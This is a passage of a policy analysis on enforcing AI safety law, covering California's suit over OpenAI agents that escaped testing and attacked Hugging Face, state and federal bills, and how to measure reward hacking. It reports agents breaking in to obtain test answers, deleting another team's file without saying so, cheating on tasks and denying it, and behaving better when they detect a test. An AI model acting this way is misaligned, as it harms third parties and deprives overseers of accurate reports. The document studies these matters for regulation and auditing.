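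Common practice among developers would help OpenAI more, but only to a point. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites testimony to Congress from evaluators such as METR that many frontier companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor models under test, or restrain the models with written instructions. If everyone works this way, OpenAI can argue that its precautions were normal. But American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

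Bonta compared AI models to cars and toys, saying "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". That is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and the word "proper" leaves nearly everything for the court to decide. The complaint and the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) both claim that the public should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments. This claim is more useful because it resembles the federal unfairness test, which depends on whether people could have avoided a harm and whether benefits outweigh it. Hugging Face could not opt out of OpenAI's tests, and a better-isolated test environment would presumably have cost much less than the attack.

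The nuisance claim is less certain. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint that was still on the walls of older homes, because they had promoted the paint decades earlier while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI can argue that there is nothing left to remove, since the July attack is over and it has changed its test environment. The state answers that later incidents show a continuing threat, which will be persuasive if agents kept escaping after OpenAI made the changes it announced in August.

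If the state wins, the judge must also write an order that OpenAI can follow. An order to test models "safely" would be vague in the same way as the FTC's order against LabMD, which a federal court threw out, although that ruling does not bind a California court. A better order might require OpenAI to disconnect certain tests from the internet, keep someone on duty who can stop them, and report every escape to the state within three days. OpenAI announced some similar measures in August, so the judge may start from what the company has already agreed to do.

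Bonta's office had already obtained a much vaguer promise. In October 2025, after OpenAI agreed to concessions over its change of corporate structure, the office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that "safety will be prioritized". A year later, the office accused OpenAI in its complaint of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The concession as announced doesn't specify how much growth a company must give up to prioritise safety.

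### New York and Illinois add deadlines and audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that, like California's law, it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and makes them publish safety frameworks. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The clearest difference is the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and usually 15 days in California.

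A shorter reporting deadline helps other potential victims only if the company knows what has happened. In July OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. A 72-hour deadline that starts on discovery would have brought a report sooner after that, but it would not have led OpenAI to find out any earlier.

Another weakness of SB 53 is that it only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, and a developer could presumably answer that it uses very few. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

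An auditor could have helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. To check whether OpenAI followed the misalignment clause, the auditor would first have had to ask what the clause required, and OpenAI would have had to answer in writing before the question affected a particular release. But a yearly audit is slow when developers release new models every few months, and an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can't object that the framework is too weak.

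### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could replace these state laws with a single federal one, but its attempts to restrict them have failed so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, supporters of a ban on such laws proposed adding one to the annual defence bill. Bonta joined a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general in opposing the proposal (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left it out of the bill.

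In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Barmann reports that a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was pending in Congress as of mid-November 2026.

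SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The Office of Emergency Services may also approve a federal law or guidance document on incident reporting if it is at least substantially equivalent to California's requirements. A developer can then meet California's reporting duty by following the approved law or guidance, but once it chooses to do so, failing to follow it violates California law. Guidance that is not binding under federal law could therefore become binding in California on developers that choose to follow it.

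A federal law could affect SB 53 and Bonta's suit differently. If Congress overrode only state laws written specifically for frontier AI, SB 53's framework duty would disappear, but the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law would remain because they apply to every business. A broader clause, covering any state law as applied to the development of AI models, could end both the duty and the suit.

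## Can alignment and interpretability be defined and measured well enough to enforce?

California's SB 53 lists things a model might do instead of defining alignment. Two bills in the US Congress use longer lists, and under one of them people could go to prison over what a model is able to do. To apply such a list, a court needs evidence about the particular model and definitions that separate forbidden from normal behaviour.

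### Two bills, two kinds of definition

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would make developers of the largest models join a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". One kind of incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines with seven behaviours. They include:

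- behaving contrary to instructions or programming
- deviating from rules that designers or operators have set
- pursuing goals other than those they intended
- subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms

Pursuing unintended goals is close to what researchers mean by misalignment, but a court would have to infer a model's goals from its behaviour. Disobeying instructions is easy to observe, but a definition of misalignment that includes it covers far too much. It would apply to a customer-service model that writes 120 words when its operator has set a limit of 100.

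The bill also doesn't specify whose instructions take priority when a developer and an operator disagree. If an operator tells a model to ignore one of its developer's safety rules, the model must either break the rule or disobey the operator. Read literally, the bill treats both as loss of control.

These flaws would do little harm, because officials would use the definition only to decide what to test for. The bill punishes developers for staying out of the programme or withholding materials officials ask for, with a fine of at least $1 million a day, but not for having a model that fits the definition. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis from a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, mentions only "a handful of small issues" with the bill.

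The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes these definitions and counts six listed characteristics. They include the capacity to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

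| | Risk Evaluation Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| **What the list describes** | Mostly what a system does | What a system is able to do |
| **Example** | Subverting a shutdown mechanism | "The capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research |
| **What follows if a system fits** | Officials estimate how likely the behaviour is | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy the system |
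| **Penalty** | At least $1 million a day for not taking part | Up to 20 years in prison in some cases |

Del Schlangen objects in Reason that the ban would cover models already in use. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and can automate research to build smarter AI. The bill would forbid both abilities. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

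This objection is strong as far as the bill's wording goes. Lawyers could argue over whether a model that doubles the speed of research "greatly" accelerates it, but the bill also covers models that simply "automate" it. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie, so the trait of deceiving humans would also be hard to limit.

The nearest thing to a reply from the sponsors came two months earlier, at the bill's launch, when Casar said it would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. His remarks concerned the temporary pause on advanced development, which is separate from the ban on systems with a listed trait, so they don't answer this complaint. The sponsors could reply more directly that they want to stop today's most advanced models. Sanders called it irresponsible to let companies that are losing control make their products "even more advanced".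 Broad coverage is an advantage for someone who wants a halt. But engineers still need to be able to tell which models a criminal law makes illegal, and under the "could lead to" wording that depends on a forecast.

Some people who want strong regulation also think the bill goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supported a federal AI agency and thought a temporary pause might be necessary, but opposed a permanent ban by one country. In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. According to Reason, the September bill uses that term once and never defines it, so the drafters of a narrower bill would have to start by defining it, which is the hardest part.

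### What a test of behaviour can prove

Once a law names a behaviour, somebody has to measure it. The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks (known as reward hacking). In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 0.8%, averaged over 25 scenarios. The worst result was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

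Cheating is a useful proxy for misalignment because the user's intent is clear in these tasks. The comparison between models is also good evidence, because they faced the same scenarios and the gap between cheating rates of 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. If a developer owes a duty of reasonable care, a rival's low rate helps to show that it could have done better. The developer might answer that its model is smaller and cheaper, and a court would then have to decide how much cheating is acceptable in a cheaper model.

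A model's own rate is less useful for predicting what a particular customer can expect. An average of 0.8% could come from a model that cheats in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembles that scenario would have a serious problem even with a model near the top of the ranking.

Cheating rates also depend on what the tester counts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, had 22 models each attempt 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the ordinary instructions, the models made 506 attempts. They passed 41.5% of them, or about 210, and cheated in 37.1% of those passes, or about 78. Those 78 are about 15% of all attempts. As a group, the models would therefore exceed a 20% legal cap on cheating if the rate were a share of passes, but not if it were a share of all attempts. An earlier audit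 by the US standards agency NIST reported cheating in 0.3% of logs from a similar test.

Enforcement also depends on detecting cheating. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. Efroni's method plants known loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. Two experts should agree on the resulting count, which makes it valuable in court, but the method may miss an agent that uses a loophole nobody planted. Asking a model whether it cheated is no substitute for this kind of detection. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

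A court might also doubt that cheating on a routine task has anything to do with catastrophe. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that it does. The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument, since the agents apparently broke in to find the answers to a test. But one case doesn't establish how often small-scale cheating leads to something worse, and a claimant would need an expert to show the connection for each model.

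### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a law allows at most one serious failure in 1,000 tasks, and a developer wants to prove that its model complies. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer needs enough clean runs that a model right at the limit would have less than a 5% chance of producing them by luck:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

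This is what statisticians mean by 95% confidence. For small rates, a handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |

If one run fails, the developer needs about 4,740 runs in total to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If a model completes 25 scenarios five times each without a failure, those 125 runs rule out only failure rates above about 2.4%.

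Three thousand runs is practical for a short task that software can grade, but much harder if each run takes a day and an expert has to read the result. A limit of 1 in 1,000 is also lenient for a popular model, because at 10 million tasks a day it would permit 10,000 failures daily. To show that a catastrophe happens less than once in a billion tasks, the developer would need 3 billion runs without one, so no court will ever see direct statistical proof of such a low rate.

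The runs must also be independent. A court can learn a lot about one scenario from 3,000 repeats of it, but very little about how the model behaves elsewhere.

### When the test differs from real use

The calculation assumes that the test runs are a random sample of the situations the model will face. That assumption can fail when agents work together. In 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer that tests agents one at a time could therefore honestly report a low cheating rate when the rate for a customer who runs them in teams is twenty or more times higher.

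Instructions also change the result. By a broader measure of cheating, Kouremetis's strictest warning cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when warned. If a developer put such a warning in its tests but not in its product, its score would not reflect how the model behaves for customers.

A harder problem is that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Suppose a model detects 90% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only 300 of 3,000 clean runs are then evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. By the table above, 300 clean runs support a failure rate below 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000. In practice nobody knows what share of tests a model detects, or therefore how far to discount the result.

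Regulators have already faced a product that behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce emissions when they detected a laboratory test, and researchers exposed this by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, which made it easy to assign blame. An AI developer may never have intended its model to recognise tests, so a ban on deliberate cheating would miss much of the problem. Checking behaviour outside the test still works, and for AI that means examining records of real use.

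Training can also raise a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models in several ways and tested them on fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score, but the models did no better on separate audits. Training a model on a quite different task, advising people on ethical dilemmas, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, and Anthropic concluded that some training of this kind carries over to new situations. A regulator who sees only the improved score can't tell which kind of training produced it.

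A law that names one public test gives developers a reason to train for it, as China's pass marks do. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. Developers can still have fair notice of a private test if the law states what it measures and the pass mark. Learner drivers, for example, know what the examiner will assess without knowing the route. But a developer that fails must be able to see the failed runs in order to contest the result.

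Test results are much better at proving a breach than at proving compliance. If a law says that a model must not disable its monitoring and a log shows that it did, a judge can find a breach. A clean record shows only that testers did not find the behaviour under the conditions they tried. Courts can use this evidence to enforce a ban on specific acts, but not a duty to "be aligned", because no particular failure would clearly breach that duty and no number of clean runs would be enough to satisfy it.

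### Three possible duties about interpretability

If a model's behaviour in a test can mislead, an alternative is to look inside the model. Researchers at Anthropic have put a lot of work into this, but they changed direction in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult to produce, and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months.

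Translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on models in production are built on tools of this kind, but the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If a tool indicates, for example, that a model was thinking about whether it was in a test, an investigator has good reason to look further, but this is weak proof of the model's intentions because the translation may be wrong and often can't be checked independently.

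A legislature that wants interpretability could impose three quite different duties.

| Duty | What an inspector could check | Enforceable today? |
|---|---|---|
| Do interpretability research | Spending, staff and computing time | Yes |
| Report what the research finds about each model | Whether the report matches the company's internal records | Yes, if the law specifies which examinations to make |
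| Understand a model to a set level before release | Nothing that experts agree on | No |

A duty to do research is the easiest to enforce, but also the easiest to satisfy without much benefit. If the law required a developer to spend 1% of its research budget on interpretability, the developer could comply by relabeling existing work. Even a developer that did the research honestly might choose small models because they are easier to study, and an inspector might then learn nothing about the model on sale.

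A duty to report findings is more useful, but on its own it would give companies a reason not to examine their models. A developer that never checks its model for signs of deception has nothing to disclose, while a more careful rival has to publish any alarming results. The law would need to specify a minimum set of examinations and require companies to report failed and inconclusive results as well. A regulator could update the set every year, since the tools are changing quickly. A court could then decide whether the company ran the examinations and reported the results truthfully, without deciding whether the tools were right.

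No unit exists for setting a required level of understanding, although such a requirement sounds like the strongest protection. "Understand 80% of the model," for example, has no agreed meaning. A regulator could use a proxy, such as planting a known flaw in each of 20 copies of a model and counting how many the developer's tools find. Even if the tools found all 20, they could still miss up to about 14% of such flaws, by the same calculation as for clean runs. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that arise in training.

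A law that demanded full understanding of models now would in practice ban the most capable ones, because no developer could comply. The CFPB's withdrawn circular on complex credit models made a milder demand, and lenders could at least use simpler models instead. A legislature may have good reasons for a ban, but it should adopt one openly, so that the debate is about whether to allow such models rather than about an undefined level of understanding.

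### What officials can check instead

Most laws so far require tangible evidence, such as documents and reports. Casar thinks letting companies act on their own risk tolerance is too weak, and said it "is not how this works in any other industry". Schuett and colleagues would be more patient while knowledge is poor, but Edelman's account of how American employers' procedures came to count as compliance supports Casar. Much depends on whether someone outside the company can check the paperwork against what happened.

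In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated how much the company's progress had accelerated. A reader with only the report could hardly have reached that conclusion. But when METR published its own assessment of the acceleration, based on internal data, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers move faster, which may well be true. The Court of Justice's solution for trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would work here too. A regulator or judge would see the full evidence and decide how much to publish.

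Incident reports show what has gone wrong in real use, including problems that tests can miss, but they don't give a failure rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, 121 of which an AI classifier rated as severe. Nobody has verified the incidents, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a slightly wrong file name. The collection also doesn't show how many tasks went well. If reports double in a year when use triples, the agents may have improved. Developers know how many tasks their models ran, so a law could require them to include that number with their incident reports, with little extra work.

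Outside auditors could go further by sampling those tasks. If an auditor draws 3,000 records at random from a month of real use and finds no serious failure, the calculation for clean runs applies properly, because the sample comes from the situations that matter. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the rate of serious failures that month was below about 1 in 1,000. An auditor who would notice only half of the failures needs about 6,000 records for the same result. The result covers only past use of that version of the model, and customers would want their private data protected. It is still better evidence than a test that the model may have recognised, and the yearly audits Illinois will require could include this sampling.

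Such an audit depends on access, and courts can enforce a duty to provide access without settling any of the scientific disputes. A judge can quickly establish whether a developer handed over a model's weights (the numbers set by training), even if experts disagree for years about whether the model is scheming. The Risk Evaluation Act would let officials demand a model's weights, code and training data. It also calls for independent and blind evaluations where feasible.
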